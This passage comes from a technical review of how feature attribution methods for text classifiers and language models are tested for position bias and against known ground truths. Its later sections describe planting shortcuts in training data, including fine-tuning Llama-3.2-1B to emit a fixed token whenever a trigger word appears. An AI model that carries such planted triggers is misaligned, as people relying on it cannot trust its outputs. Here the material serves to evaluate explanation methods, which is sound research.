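Moving the words also makes it easier to choose a reference. No simple lexical reference suits both a method that picks tokens at random and one that correctly picks an informative word such as "because". A uniform reference for positions suits both, provided that the model relies on "because" equally wherever it stands. The random method picks each position equally often, and so does the faithful method, since it picks "because", which appears in every position in turn.

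### Three sentences in six orders

Kamp and colleagues moved whole sentences. From texts annotated for causal relations, they drew sets of three sentences that were either all causal or all non-causal, and joined each set in every possible order. The 900 training sets gave 5,400 inputs and the 100 test sets gave 600, half of them causal. One causal set has a sentence about greenhouse gas emissions (A), one about energy radiated into space (B) and one about travel times (C). The six orders are:

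`ABC   ACB   BAC   BCA   CAB   CBA`

Across the six possible orders of sentences A, B and C, each sentence appears in each position twice. If A contains the dominant causal signal and a method finds it in every order, two of the six top-1 tokens will be in each position.

Using all six orders also balances sentence length across positions. A has 28 words, B has 15 and C has 21, so a method that picks words at random will pick a word from A 44 per cent of the time. But over the six orders, each position contains every sentence twice, 128 words in total, and so receives a third of the random picks. Topic clues, such as the word "emissions", also move with their sentences.

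The repetition probably helped BERT and ModernBERT reach F1 scores above 0.98. If a classifier judged single sentences correctly 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, a majority vote over three sentences would be right 97 per cent of the time.

Kamp and colleagues measured position bias separately for causal and non-causal inputs. Bias-cons, the average distance between runs with different seeds, ranged from 0.03 to 0.15. LIME was the most consistent method, while Integrated Gradients and its version multiplied by the input reached 0.13 and 0.15 on BERT. Kamp and colleagues attribute the low values partly to having only three positions. The design also reduces sampling noise, because a method that finds the same sentence in all six orders always splits its picks evenly across the three positions. With 300 inputs per class, two runs of a method that picks at random would be about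 0.04 apart.

For BERT, the top-1 tokens fell slightly more often in the last sentence, especially in non-causal inputs. ModernBERT showed almost no position bias on non-causal inputs, where Bias-agg (the distance from the uniform reference) was 0.01 to 0.03 for all methods. A random method would score about 0.01 to 0.03, depending on how independent the ten runs are.

For ModernBERT on causal inputs, bias-agg was 0.11 with Partition SHAP and 0.01 with LIME. A score of 0.11 could mean that one place held 46 per cent of the top-1 tokens and the other two held 27 per cent each, while a score of 0.01 means that each place's share was within about a percentage point of a third. Both methods explained the same classifiers on the same inputs, so differences in the words or models cannot account for the gap. Partition SHAP's token groups, which can change with sentence order, may contribute to it.

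### What the sentence design gives up

The design measures position by sentence rather than by token, with three positions instead of the 20 in the random strings. It cannot detect a preference for a place within the sentence. For example, a method that always picked the first word of the longest sentence would have a Bias-agg of exactly 0. The maximum score is also lower, at 0.68 instead of 0.92. The design does not help to score lexical bias either, because rotating the sentences leaves the word frequencies as uneven as before.

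A more serious problem is that the three sentences share a label, so a classifier that read only the last one could still be right nearly every time. A faithful method would then put every top-1 token in the last sentence and get the maximum bias score. Kamp and colleagues trained on all six orders so that the models would not associate the signal with one position. This removes any reward for preferring a position, but it doesn't penalise a preference the model already has. The explanations that favour the last sentence for BERT may therefore be accurate.

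### A window that slides over the text

Rahimi and colleagues moved single words through the positions while keeping them in their natural order. They placed a ten-word window at the start of a text, had a language model predict the next word, and then shifted the window by one word. A three-word window over "Heavy rain caused floods downstream" shows the effect:

`Heavy rain caused`

`rain caused floods`

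`caused floods downstream`

As the window moves forward one word at a time, the word "caused" is third, then second, then first. With ten-word windows, words near the start or end of a text do not appear in all ten positions, so Rahimi and colleagues left them out. A story of 957 words gives 948 windows, and 939 of its words appear in all ten positions.

They used eight texts of 310 to 957 words (two spoken stories, three Wikipedia articles and three scientific texts) and a scrambled copy of one story. Of the four models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo-2.7B learn a vector for each position, as BERT does, and Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B use rotary encodings, as ModernBERT does.

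The sliding-window design balances the words at each position, but the prediction task changes as the window moves. The model predicts the word right after "caused" when "caused" is last in the window, and a word ten places after it when "caused" is first. The next word usually depends more on its immediate neighbours than on distant words, so even a perfect explanation of a perfect model would not give the ten positions equal scores. An uneven profile therefore shows where importance lies, but its distance from a uniform distribution does not measure error. The sentence design avoids this problem because the label stays the same in all six orders.

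### How layer conductance works

Rahimi and colleagues scored the positions with layer conductance, which extends Integrated Gradients to the inside of a network. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define the conductance of a hidden unit as the part of the Integrated Gradients attribution that flows through it. As the input moves from the blank reference input to the real one, the hidden unit changes and the output changes with it. The chain rule of calculus separates these two effects. For one position s in one layer, the score is

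C(s) = Σ_d ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂h_{s,d}) × (∂h_{s,d}/∂α) dα

Here f is the model's score for its predicted next token, h_{s,d} is the d-th number in the hidden vector at position s, and α is the fraction of the path covered. The first factor is how sensitive the prediction is to that number, and the second is how fast the number changes along the path. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) showed that this total equals a path version of Integrated Gradients applied to the hidden layer. Rahimi and colleagues used the Captum software library, whose *Layer Attribution* documentation describes a routine that returns the total for each hidden neuron.

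Conductance keeps the main properties of Integrated Gradients. It gives a hidden unit credit even if the unit's effect has levelled off at the real input, and the scores in each layer add up to the same total as the input scores. Rahimi and colleagues divided the scores by their sum, added up the scores for the pieces of each word, and averaged over all words to get a profile of ten shares for each layer.

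These shares belong to positions in the network, not directly to the input words. Suppose a model adds 0.3 from the first of two words to 0.2 from the second and reads its answer from the second position. At the input, the first word has 60 per cent of the importance. After a layer copies the first word's contribution into the second position, that position has 100 per cent, although the first word still affects the answer as much as before.

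### Recency, primacy and word class

Rahimi and colleagues summarised each profile by the share of importance on its last two positions (recency) and on its first two (primacy). If all positions were equally important, each share would be 0.2. In all four models, recency was about 0.3 to 0.4 in early layers and rose steadily with depth, until nearly all the importance was on the last word in the final layer. Primacy was highest in early layers. It exceeded 0.25 in Llama-3 and GPT-Neo but stayed low in every layer of Phi-2. The dip in the middle was deeper with a window of 50 words, which was tested on the two stories and the scrambled copy.

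The final result follows from the architecture. These models compute the next word from the last position's final vector, so no other position can have any importance in the final layer. A BERT classifier computes its answer from the start marker's final vector, so the same measure would put all the importance in its final layer on that marker. The increase in recency with depth therefore need not mean that deeper layers are biased toward recent words.

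Function words leaned more towards the end of the window than content words did. To test this difference, Rahimi and colleagues shuffled the class labels among the words 1,000 times for each layer, corrected for the number of layers, and required a significant result in the same direction in all four models. The difference was significant in most layers with ten words, but only in early layers with 50 words and three models.

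This analysis excluded the scrambled story because including it would have counted the same words twice. Analysing it separately could help explain the difference. Scrambling breaks the grammatical links between neighbouring words, such as a determiner and its noun. If function words in the scrambled story still had more of their importance near the end, those links could not be the reason.

### What scrambled text controls

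Scrambling a text puts its words in random order. This removes grammar and sentence meaning but keeps word frequencies, so scrambled text lies between natural text and the random strings of Kamp and colleagues. It can show that a position pattern does not depend on word order, but not that the pattern would also appear if all words were equally common. The eight natural texts differ in vocabulary, but they are all English and probably share many of their most common words.

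Position profiles from the nine texts had average correlations above 0.99 in every model. Rahimi and colleagues conclude that the patterns are internal to the models and do not depend on the content. But one large peak can produce such a correlation by itself. For example, suppose two invented profiles both give the last position 82 per cent. The shares of the other nine positions rise from 0 to 4 per cent in equal steps in the first profile and fall from 4 to 0 in the second. The two profiles rank the first nine positions in opposite order, yet their correlation is 0.995.

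This matters most in the deepest layers, where the last position dominates. In early layers, the peak is smaller, so a correlation of 0.99 is stronger evidence that the whole profile is stable. Comparing the profiles again without the last position would show how much of the agreement depends on the peak.

Averaging can also hide differences. Each profile combines hundreds of words, so individual windows may vary widely around it. Only eight of the 36 pairs of texts involve the scrambled story, so if the reported correlation is an average over all the pairs, those eight could average as low as about 0.955 without pulling the overall figure below 0.99.

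### Two readings of similar evidence

Rahimi and colleagues treat their position pattern as a property of the model. Kamp and colleagues also controlled for words and position, but concluded that their bias was likely to come from the attribution method rather than the model. The two studies tested different models, so both conclusions could be true. Moving the words rules out the words as the cause of a pattern, but it doesn't show whether the pattern comes from the model or the attribution method.

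Stability across texts does not distinguish between them either. Rahimi and colleagues cite this stability as evidence that the patterns are not specific to their method, but a faulty method that always scored the last position highest would also give the same profile for every text, scrambled or not.

Dhamdhere and colleagues met the same difficulty when they tested conductance by removing single filters from an image classifier and comparing the effect with four importance scores. Gradient times activation had a correlation of 0.92 with the effect of removing a filter, and conductance had a correlation of 0.79. They discount the higher figure because removing one unit at a time resembles taking a gradient, which gives gradient times activation an artificial advantage.

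### What a model's own position bias should look like

A theory of how information moves through a transformer can predict a position pattern without using an attribution method. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, developed one for causal models, in which each token can use information only from itself and earlier tokens. GPT-2 and Llama-3 are causal models, but BERT and ModernBERT are not. The theory describes each layer by a matrix:

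R = (1 − λ)I + λA

Row i of A gives the amount each token contributes to token i through attention. The identity matrix I represents the residual connection, which carries each token's vector past the attention step unchanged. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of attention relative to the residual connection. Multiplying the matrices of all layers gives each input token's share in the last position, where the model makes its prediction.

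The table shows this calculation for three tokens, each of which attends equally to every token available to it. λ is 0.5 in every row except the last.

| Layers | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 2, without residual connections (λ = 1) | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The first token's share grows with every layer because the token reaches the last position both directly and through the second token. The residual connection preserves the third token's share. After two or three layers, the second token, in the middle, has the smallest share, so the profile is U-shaped. Position encodings that favor nearby tokens shift more of the share towards the end.

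The same table explains why recency grows with depth in the sliding-window study. Layer conductance measures how much the remaining layers draw from each position, and the number of remaining layers falls with depth, reaching zero after the last layer. Going deeper into the model therefore corresponds to reading the first four rows from the bottom up, and the last position's share rises from 0.30 to 1. Any causal transformer that behaves roughly like this will show more recency in later layers. This supports the view that the pattern comes from the model, but the cause is the route information takes and not necessarily a growing preference for recent words.

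Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that without residual connections, influence eventually collapses onto the first token as a causal model gets deeper. Trained models do not show this collapse. Fixing λ at 0.5 does not prevent it, because after 24 layers the direct residual path would preserve less than a ten-millionth of the last token's original share. Herasimchyk and colleagues instead estimated λ for each layer from the sizes of the attention and residual vectors.

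They compared the predictions with measured influence in ten trained models on three collections of text. They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the shares must move along the text to turn one profile into the other. Unlike the Jensen-Shannon distance, it is smaller for a shift to the next position than for a shift to the other end. The average distance was 0.09 with the measured λ, compared with 0.62 for attention alone and 0.60 for a fixed λ of 0.5.

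Herasimchyk and colleagues measured influence by the size of the gradient at each token. On one of the collections, they also replaced single token embeddings with zeros and recorded the change in output. The two measures gave similar profiles, on average 0.06 apart. The two methods could still share a fault, but a theory that uses neither method's scores predicts nearly the same shape.

They also changed six of the models by multiplying the output of every attention step by 0.8 or 1.2, and predicted how the importance of the first and last 26 tokens would change. All 24 changes went in the predicted direction, although four were too small to distinguish from zero. The theory predicted their size poorly. In one model, it predicted that weaker attention would raise the share of the last tokens by 8.4 percentage points, but the share rose by 2.3.

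If a position bias comes from the architecture, some of it should exist before training. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) found a U-shaped gradient profile in a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights. Removing the rotary position encodings hardly changed the profile (rank correlation 0.99). The trained model's profile kept the U shape but also had sharp spikes. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, the spikes appeared at the boundaries. A peak at token 300 could therefore be mistaken for a position effect when a change of document caused it.

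### Position bias in models that read both ways

None of these predictions transfers directly to BERT or ModernBERT, in which tokens also receive information from later tokens. Without the causal restriction, the first token has no built-in advantage, so the most likely causes of any position effect are the position encodings and the training data.

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of position in small networks that had to find the label of a matching item in a list of eight. Each comparison used two test lists that had identical content at two positions and differed only in which of the two held the correct answer, so any difference in accuracy had to come from position. They trained two-layer networks on lists whose correct answer was always first or last. With position encodings, the networks learned to favor both ends, whether or not they had a causal restriction. A causal network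 without position encodings learned to favor only the start.

Yu and colleagues found similar flexibility in ModernBERT after training it to search documents. They moved the relevant passage through ten positions in the same document and measured the model's similarity score for the document and the query. The score peaked at the first position when the training passages came from the beginning of documents, at the fourth when they came from the middle, and at the ninth when they came from the end. The gap between the best and worst positions was 0.0215 after training on beginnings but only 0.0019 after balanced training.

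Unlike balanced retrieval training, the six-order design does not penalise a model for ignoring part of the text, which may be why BERT could remain biased towards the last sentence. Its bias before fine-tuning is hard to infer from Yu and colleagues' results. They compared the embedding of each whole document with those of its ten segments, and BERT's results formed a shallow U across the segments, with a total range of only 0.042.

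They also trained a version of BERT with all its position vectors fixed at zero. After training on beginnings, normal BERT's retrieval score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by 0.030 with each step towards the end of the text. After training on endings, it rose by 0.048 per step. Without position vectors, both slopes were close to zero, although the model could still find documents.

Removing position vectors could also separate the model's effect from the attribution method's in the causal-relation experiment. Without these vectors, BERT treats its input as an unordered collection of tokens, so all six orders of three sentences produce the same output. A faithful method must then give each token the same score in every order. Identical tokens, such as the full stops of the three sentences, would tie, and the experimenter would have to break these ties at random. Any remaining bias towards the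 last sentence, beyond chance, would have to come from the attribution method.

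## Datasets in which the right explanation is known

Even when the same words pass through every position, a remaining bias could come from either the model or the attribution method. Telling which requires knowing which tokens the model relies on. Several groups have therefore built datasets, and sometimes models, with a ground-truth attribution, which is a set of tokens that must be the right explanation because of how the data or model was made. These range from the most artificial, which use networks with hand-chosen weights, to the most natural, which use real sentences with a few words changed.

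### Networks built by hand

Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set all the weights of four LSTMs by hand. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. The four networks solve three tasks on strings of letters or brackets without error.

In the counting task, the network decides whether a string has more `a`s than `b`s. Its memory is a single counter c, which starts at zero:

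c increases by 0.46 for each `a` and decreases by 0.46 for each `b`

score for "true" = tanh(c)

The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The network outputs "true" if the score exceeds 0.22. For `aaabb`, the counter ends at 0.46 and the score is 0.43, so the output is "true". For `aabb`, both are 0, so the output is "false".

Each `a` raises the counter by the same amount that each `b` lowers it, regardless of position. Hao therefore expected scores of about the same size for all letters, positive for `a` and negative for `b`. The table shows the scores that the study's five methods give for `aaabb`, calculated from Hao's weights. Occlusion replaces one token's input with zeros and records the change in the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards through the network, dividing it at each step among the parts in proportion to their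 contributions.

| Method | Each `a` | Each `b` |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.43 | −0.43 |
| LRP | 0.43 | −0.43 |
| Gradient times input | 0.32 | −0.32 |
| Occlusion | 0.43 | −0.30 |
| Plain gradient, summed | 0 | 0 |

The plain gradient fails because Hao adds up its two parts, which are equal and opposite. Taking the norm instead would have given every letter the same positive score, which is the right size but loses the sign. LRP fails on other strings, such as `aabbb`. The counter is back at zero after four letters, so LRP gives those letters no score and assigns the whole score to the last `b`. This looks like a strong position bias, although the network treats all positions alike. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients matched Hao's expectations throughout this task, so they add no position bias on this network.

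The methods did worse on another task, in which the network must detect `ab`, `bc`, `cd` or `dc`, with gaps allowed between the two letters. Hao built two networks that classify every string identically. One counts letters and pairs. The other simulates a finite-state automaton, a machine that moves from state to state as it reads, and overwrites its memory at every step. On the automaton network, the plain gradient, gradient times input and LRP gave a score only to the last letter, even in `aacb`, where the answer also depends on an `a`. On the counting network, gradient times input usually found both letters of a pair. The same method can therefore show an extreme position bias on one model and none on another that gives the same answers, so the bias may depend on the combination of method and model.

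Hao also ran a deletion test on 100 strings, repeatedly removing the highest-scoring letter until none of the four pairs remained. A shortened string is still a valid input for the task, so the test avoids the usual objection to deletion. The best possible order removes 42.7 per cent of the letters on average, and a random order removes 96.1 per cent. Integrated Gradients removed 47.5 per cent on the counting version but 94.9 per cent on the automaton, hardly better than chance. In the third task, predicting the next closing bracket, the three gradient methods gave every token a score of zero. Each of the five methods failed on at least one network.

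Some of these failures come from the extreme weights. In Hao's networks, these weights push the internal units onto the nearly flat part of the tanh curve, where the gradient is close to zero. Trained networks may be less extreme, and *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence of this. It pairs small hand-made networks with synthetic tables of numbers, and each pair isolates one behavior. In one pair, some features cancel the effect of others, as a recent dose of a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature less reassuring. Integrated Gradients had an average squared error of 0.175 on the hand-made network and 0.060 on a network trained for the same task. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many units, so fewer gradients vanish completely.

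Known answers also help find programming errors. DeepLIFT, a method that compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input, had an error of 62.9 on one of these tests, where a correct method should score zero. Lee and colleagues found that the Captum library applied a normalisation step in the wrong place. Correcting this removed the error. Without a known answer, researchers could have mistaken the faulty scores for a legitimate disagreement between methods.

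Deletion tests can't replace a known answer. *AttributionLab* (2023) compared eight methods on an image task with designed ground-truth masks. Integrated Gradients ranked first on both a deletion test and its reverse, an insertion test, but seventh when compared with the masks. Across the methods, the mask ranking correlated moderately with the deletion ranking (0.47) and hardly at all with the insertion ranking (0.02).

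### Ground truth from interventions

A less artificial option is to train a model on synthetic data and find out what it relies on by changing its inputs. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, do this for black-and-white images, tables and time series, though not for text. They define the true importance of a part S of the input x as

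g = f(x) − f(x without S)

where f is the model's output. Because the data are synthetic, they can remove a part, such as a bird's wings, without leaving a hole or an unnatural patch. The ground truth describes the trained model even if the model learned something undesirable. They tested nine explanation methods and found significant limitations.

Defining a part's true importance as the effect of removing it alone works poorly when parts are redundant. In Hao's string `aacb`, removing either `a` leaves the pair `ab` intact, so each `a` gets a true importance of zero, even though removing both destroys the pair. A method that divides the credit between the two `a`s would count as wrong, although Hao treats both as relevant. The definition is also a form of leave-one-out, so it favors methods that work in a similar way, as Ju and colleagues' objection to deletion tests implies.

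### Shortcuts planted in real text

Researchers can also start from real data and add a feature that determines the label. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) proposed modifying datasets this way to create a ground truth. Bastings and colleagues developed a detailed version for text classifiers, using film reviews from two datasets and Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as toxic or not.

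They first added invented tokens to the model's vocabulary, so that no existing text could contradict the shortcut. They then copied some of the original texts, inserted the tokens at random places and changed each label to match. These copies made the dataset 20 per cent larger. They used three types of shortcut:

- **Single token.** A text with `#0` has label 0, and a text with `#1` has label 1.
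- **Token in context.** The same two tokens determine the label, but only if a third invented token is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** Both `#0` and `#1` are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

The two-token shortcuts imitate patterns in real reviews, where "3 out of 10" reveals the rating but "3" alone does not. For these shortcuts, Bastings and colleagues also inserted single invented tokens into some original texts without changing the labels, so that the model would be less likely to treat the synthetic texts differently from the rest.

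Two checks establish that a model relies on the shortcut. The model should reach nearly 100 per cent accuracy on a test set in which every text contains the shortcut, and a model trained only on the original data should do no better than chance on the same texts. BERT reached at least 99.7 per cent on all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, and models trained without the shortcut got 50 per cent. The shortcut training lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary text by at most 0.6 percentage points. Sarpong and Commey consider the protocol important because it provides a controlled ground truth for what a model relies on, which human annotations alone cannot provide.

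Precision is the share of the planted tokens that a method ranks first, for single-token shortcuts, or in the top two, for the others. The table gives the range over the nine combinations. The Integrated Gradients results use the reference input that worked best on average for each model, and the LIME results use 3,000 copies altered with the token for unknown words.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
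| Plain gradient, L2 norm | 0.87 to 1.00 | 0.37 to 1.00 |
| Plain gradient, mean | 0.34 to 0.46 | 0.20 to 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 to 0.59 | 0.35 to 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.47 to 0.99 | 0.67 to 1.00 |
| LIME | 0.59 to 1.00 | 0.66 to 1.00 |

The norm of the plain gradient was clearly the best choice for BERT. On the LSTM, it found only about half of the tokens in two-token shortcuts, while gradient times input found all single-token shortcuts. A method's settings mattered as much as the choice of method. With other reference inputs, the precision of Integrated Gradients on BERT fell as low as 0.10.

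The accuracy checks are weaker for the two-token shortcuts. In the test set for the token-in-context shortcut, every text contains the third token, so a model that ignored this token could still get everything right. A faithful method would then find only one of the two planted tokens and have a precision of about 0.50. The original texts with single invented tokens make it less likely that a model ignores the third token, but testing it on texts that contain only one of the tokens would show whether it uses both. This is a small concern for BERT, because the gradient norm ranked both tokens at the top almost every time.

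Another worry is that the review's own words may support the planted label. If a positive review contains a shortcut for the positive label, a faithful method might divide the credit between the shortcut and the review's other words. Bastings and colleagues repeated the test with shortcuts that contradicted the original label and got very similar results. But they trained each model only once, and changing the random seed can change explanations considerably.

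### Later tests with more natural shortcuts

Invented tokens that always determine the label are an extreme case. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) make this criticism in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* and use actors' names in film reviews instead. They chose one "good" actor to go with positive reviews and one "bad" actor to go with negative ones, and swapped these names into excerpts that already mentioned an actor. The classifier was GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

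When 0.3 per cent of the training reviews contained a planted name, replacing the original names with the bad actor's lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 84 to 54 per cent. The good actor's name lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 70 to 33 per cent. When 1 per cent of the reviews contained a planted name, the model misclassified every review whose actor pointed to the wrong label. Even a name that occurred in 0.1 per cent of the reviews, and matched the label in only 80 per cent of those, lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points. An experimenter can therefore vary how strongly the model relies on the shortcut, which Bastings and colleagues' design does not allow.

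Eshuijs and colleagues then put either the bad actor's name or a random one into 1,000 positive reviews and measured how well each method's scores separated the two. LIME did better than Integrated Gradients. They also tested a new method of their own, which adds up each token's contribution through the attention heads that push the output towards a label. It did about as well as LIME on one measure and better on another, but they had designed it after studying how GPT-2 processes these same planted names, so it may have had an advantage.

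Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a newer model, Llama-3.2-1B, to answer with one fixed token whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. They then measured the share of each method's attribution that fell on the trigger. In the version that responded to the trigger most reliably, removing one token at a time gave the trigger 100 per cent, an approximation of Shapley values 67 per cent, LIME 37 per cent and Integrated Gradients 4 per cent. The perfect score for removal is not surprising, because the model was trained to make its answer depend on whether the trigger was present. In a version that responded less reliably, no method gave the trigger more than 8 per cent. Integrated Gradients came last in both versions.

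Integrated Gradients has performed poorly on planted words in GPT-2 and Llama as well as BERT. Neither later study tested the plain gradient, so its excellent result is known only for BERT and one kind of invented token.

A method might also highlight a planted token for a reason unrelated to the shortcut. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, showed this with photographs of cats and dogs. They trained one group of networks on photographs with a watermark on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, a second group with the watermark on half of each, and a third without watermarks. The first group learned the shortcut, since its area under the ROC curve (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the animal. Yet five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in all three groups. The presence of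 a watermark in the test image explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in the watermarked area's importance, compared with at most 3 per cent for whether the watermark had indicated the class in training.

Some of the highlights may still be faithful, because an unfamiliar or distracting watermark can change a network's output. But a high score for a planted feature does not by itself show that the method detected a learned shortcut. In text, a token with an unusually large embedding could stand out in the same way. Bastings and colleagues' second model, trained without the shortcut, could serve as a control. If a method also ranked the invented token first for that model, its high precision would need another explanation. Eshuijs and colleagues' random names are a partial control, because they occupy the same place in the same review.

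### Real sentences with minimal edits

The most natural design adds nothing foreign to the text. Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *GECOBench*, whose benchmark they have since revised, took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of popular books and wrote a female, a male and a non-binary version of each, 4,830 in total. The classifier has to say which version it is reading. One sentence has these versions:

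`She touches the heart of her Aunt.`

`He touches the heart of his Aunt.`

`They touch the heart of their Aunt.`

In these examples, only words that refer to the subject change. In a second dataset, all gendered words change, so "Aunt" becomes "Uncle" or "Parent's Sibling". Since the rest of the sentence is the same in every version, only the changed words can reveal the class, and Wilming and colleagues use the gendered words as the ground truth. A complete ground truth also has to include the verb, because "touch" instead of "touches" reveals the non-binary version.

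They score explanations by mass accuracy. After rescaling the scores so that none is negative and they add up to 1, one adds up the scores of the ground-truth words:

MA = Σ sⱼ hⱼ

Here sⱼ is the rescaled score of word j, and hⱼ is 1 if word j belongs to the ground truth and 0 otherwise. Suppose a method scores the words of the female sentence 0.40, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.15. With "She" and "her" as the ground truth, mass accuracy is 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60. A method that gave the whole score to "She" would have a mass accuracy of 1, even though it missed "her". Wilming and colleagues intend this, because a model may need only one of the two words.

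The number of ground-truth words affects the score. If "Aunt" also counts, the mass accuracy of the same explanation rises to 0.75. Random scores would average 0.29 with two ground-truth words out of seven and 0.43 with three. Most methods stayed below 0.25 on the dataset where only the subject's words changed, and often exceeded it on the one where all gendered words did. The number of ground-truth words probably accounts for part of this gap.

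Integrated Gradients had the highest mass accuracy of the eight attribution methods for every version of BERT on both datasets. LIME and Gradient SHAP, which approximates Shapley values with gradients, also did well. But none of the eight matched a simple comparison method that calculates how each word's frequency varies with the label. Since that method scored highest without using the model, mass accuracy here measures agreement with the data, which is not the same as faithfulness.

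### Pre-training as a measured confounder

Neither random strings nor planted tokens remove the effects of a model's pre-training. Wilming and colleagues tried to measure these effects by training different parts of BERT. They also trained a small network from scratch on the gender data alone, with one attention layer and embeddings of 64 numbers instead of BERT's 768. This network was never trained on text in which, say, kitchens occur more often with women than with men. If explanations for BERT highlight "kitchen" and explanations for the small network do not, pre-training is a likely cause.

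| Model | Accuracy, all gendered words changed | Accuracy, only the subject's words changed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, only the output layer trained | 98.7% | 90.2% |
| BERT, new embeddings and output layer | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| BERT, fine-tuned embeddings and new output layer | 99.8% | 97.4% |
| BERT, fine-tuned embeddings and attention, new output layer | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| Small network without pre-training | 99.5% | 85.1% |

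Almost all methods had much higher mass accuracy on the small network. Gradient times input came very close to the comparison method that uses only the data. Wilming and colleagues conclude that gender bias from pre-training makes the explanations worse. But the small network differs from BERT in size and depth as well as in pre-training, and any of these could make its explanations easier to compute. A full-sized BERT with random starting weights would be a better control, although the 3,864 training sentences might be too few to train it.

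The comparison between versions of BERT is cleaner because they share an architecture. When all gendered words changed, the two versions with trained embeddings and fixed attention layers had better explanations than either the version with only a new output layer or the one whose attention layers were also fine-tuned. All four were at least 98.7 per cent accurate on this dataset, so differences in accuracy can hardly explain the result. Wilming and colleagues infer that BERT's original embeddings contain much of the bias.

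Another possible explanation is that freezing the attention layers forces training to store most of what it learns in the embeddings of words such as "she" and "his", where attribution methods can easily find it. When the attention layers are free to change, the model can spread the same information through the network. This would account for the poorer explanations of the fully fine-tuned version, even though that version should have lost at least as much of its original bias. One could test the two accounts by replacing words such as "kitchen" with neutral ones and checking which version's output changes more.

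### Why the two rankings differ

For BERT, Bastings and colleagues recommend the plain gradient with a norm over more complex methods, while Integrated Gradients leads in GECOBench. The measures themselves could produce this reversal. Suppose a text has ten tokens and one of them is the right answer:

| Method | Score of the right token | Scores of the others | Precision | Mass accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
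| A | 0.19 | 0.09 each | 1 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.42 for one, 0.18 in total for the rest | 0 | 0.40 |

Method A always ranks the right token first but spreads its scores widely. Norm-based scores are likely to spread this way because a norm is positive for every token that affects the output. Method B concentrates its scores on two tokens and puts the wrong one slightly ahead. A therefore scores higher on precision, and B scores higher on mass accuracy. Calculating both measures on both datasets would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure.

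The methods' settings may also explain some of the difference, since they changed Bastings and colleagues' results so much and Wilming and colleagues used each method's defaults. The tokens differ too, since "she" is a very common word with a pre-trained embedding, whereas `#1` gets all its meaning from the shortcut. Finally, Bastings and colleagues verified that their models relied on the planted tokens, but Wilming and colleagues derived their ground truth from the labels.

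### True to the data or true to the model

A word can predict the label in the data without the model using it. An explanation is correct in the model-centred sense if it identifies what influences the model's output, and in the data-centred sense if it identifies what is related to the label. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, showed that Shapley values can meet either standard, depending on how one fills in the missing features. Suppose two features always have the same value and the model uses only the first. Filling in each missing feature independently of the others gives the first feature all the credit. Inferring missing features from the known ones splits the credit equally, because knowing either feature is as good as knowing both.

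Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between the model-centred and data-centred versions depends on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what would change the bank's decision, so the explanation should be true to the model. In their test on real loan data, changing the features that the model-centred version ranked highest reduced the predicted risk of default much more than changing those that the data-centred version ranked highest. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response wants to learn about the biology rather than about one particular model. In a simulation where the response depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the data-centred version found more of the 40. Chen and colleagues consider the model-centred version better for most uses of explanations.

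Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, defend the data-centred view. They propose that a feature should get a non-zero score only if it is statistically related to the label, and call this the statistical association property. Their simplest counterexample to existing methods has a label Y and an unrelated source of noise X₂. The model sees X₂ and a second feature:

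X₁ = Y − X₂

The best model adds the two features, which cancels the noise and gives exactly Y. If Y is 1 and X₂ is 5, then X₁ is −4 and the sum is 1. X₂ contains no information about the label on its own, but the model cannot recover Y without it. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. Age, for example, may be unrelated to a disease but still help a model predict the disease from a patient's blood pressure. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) found that several attribution methods give suppressors non-zero scores. Haufe and colleagues list the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP among them.

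On the model-centred view, these scores are correct because the model does use X₂. Haufe and colleagues reply that people take a high score to mean the feature is informative. A doctor who sees a high score for age may conclude that the disease depends on age or, knowing that it doesn't, reject a good model. The same weights can also combine independent clues in one dataset and cancel noise in another, so nobody can interpret them without knowing the data. These are good reasons to tell users what a score means, but they do not show that the method misdescribed the model.

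The two definitions conflict directly on Bastings and colleagues' shortcuts. The table assumes equally common labels.

| Shortcut | Tokens that determine the label | Tokens related to the label on their own |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | `#0` or `#1` | `#0` and `#1` |
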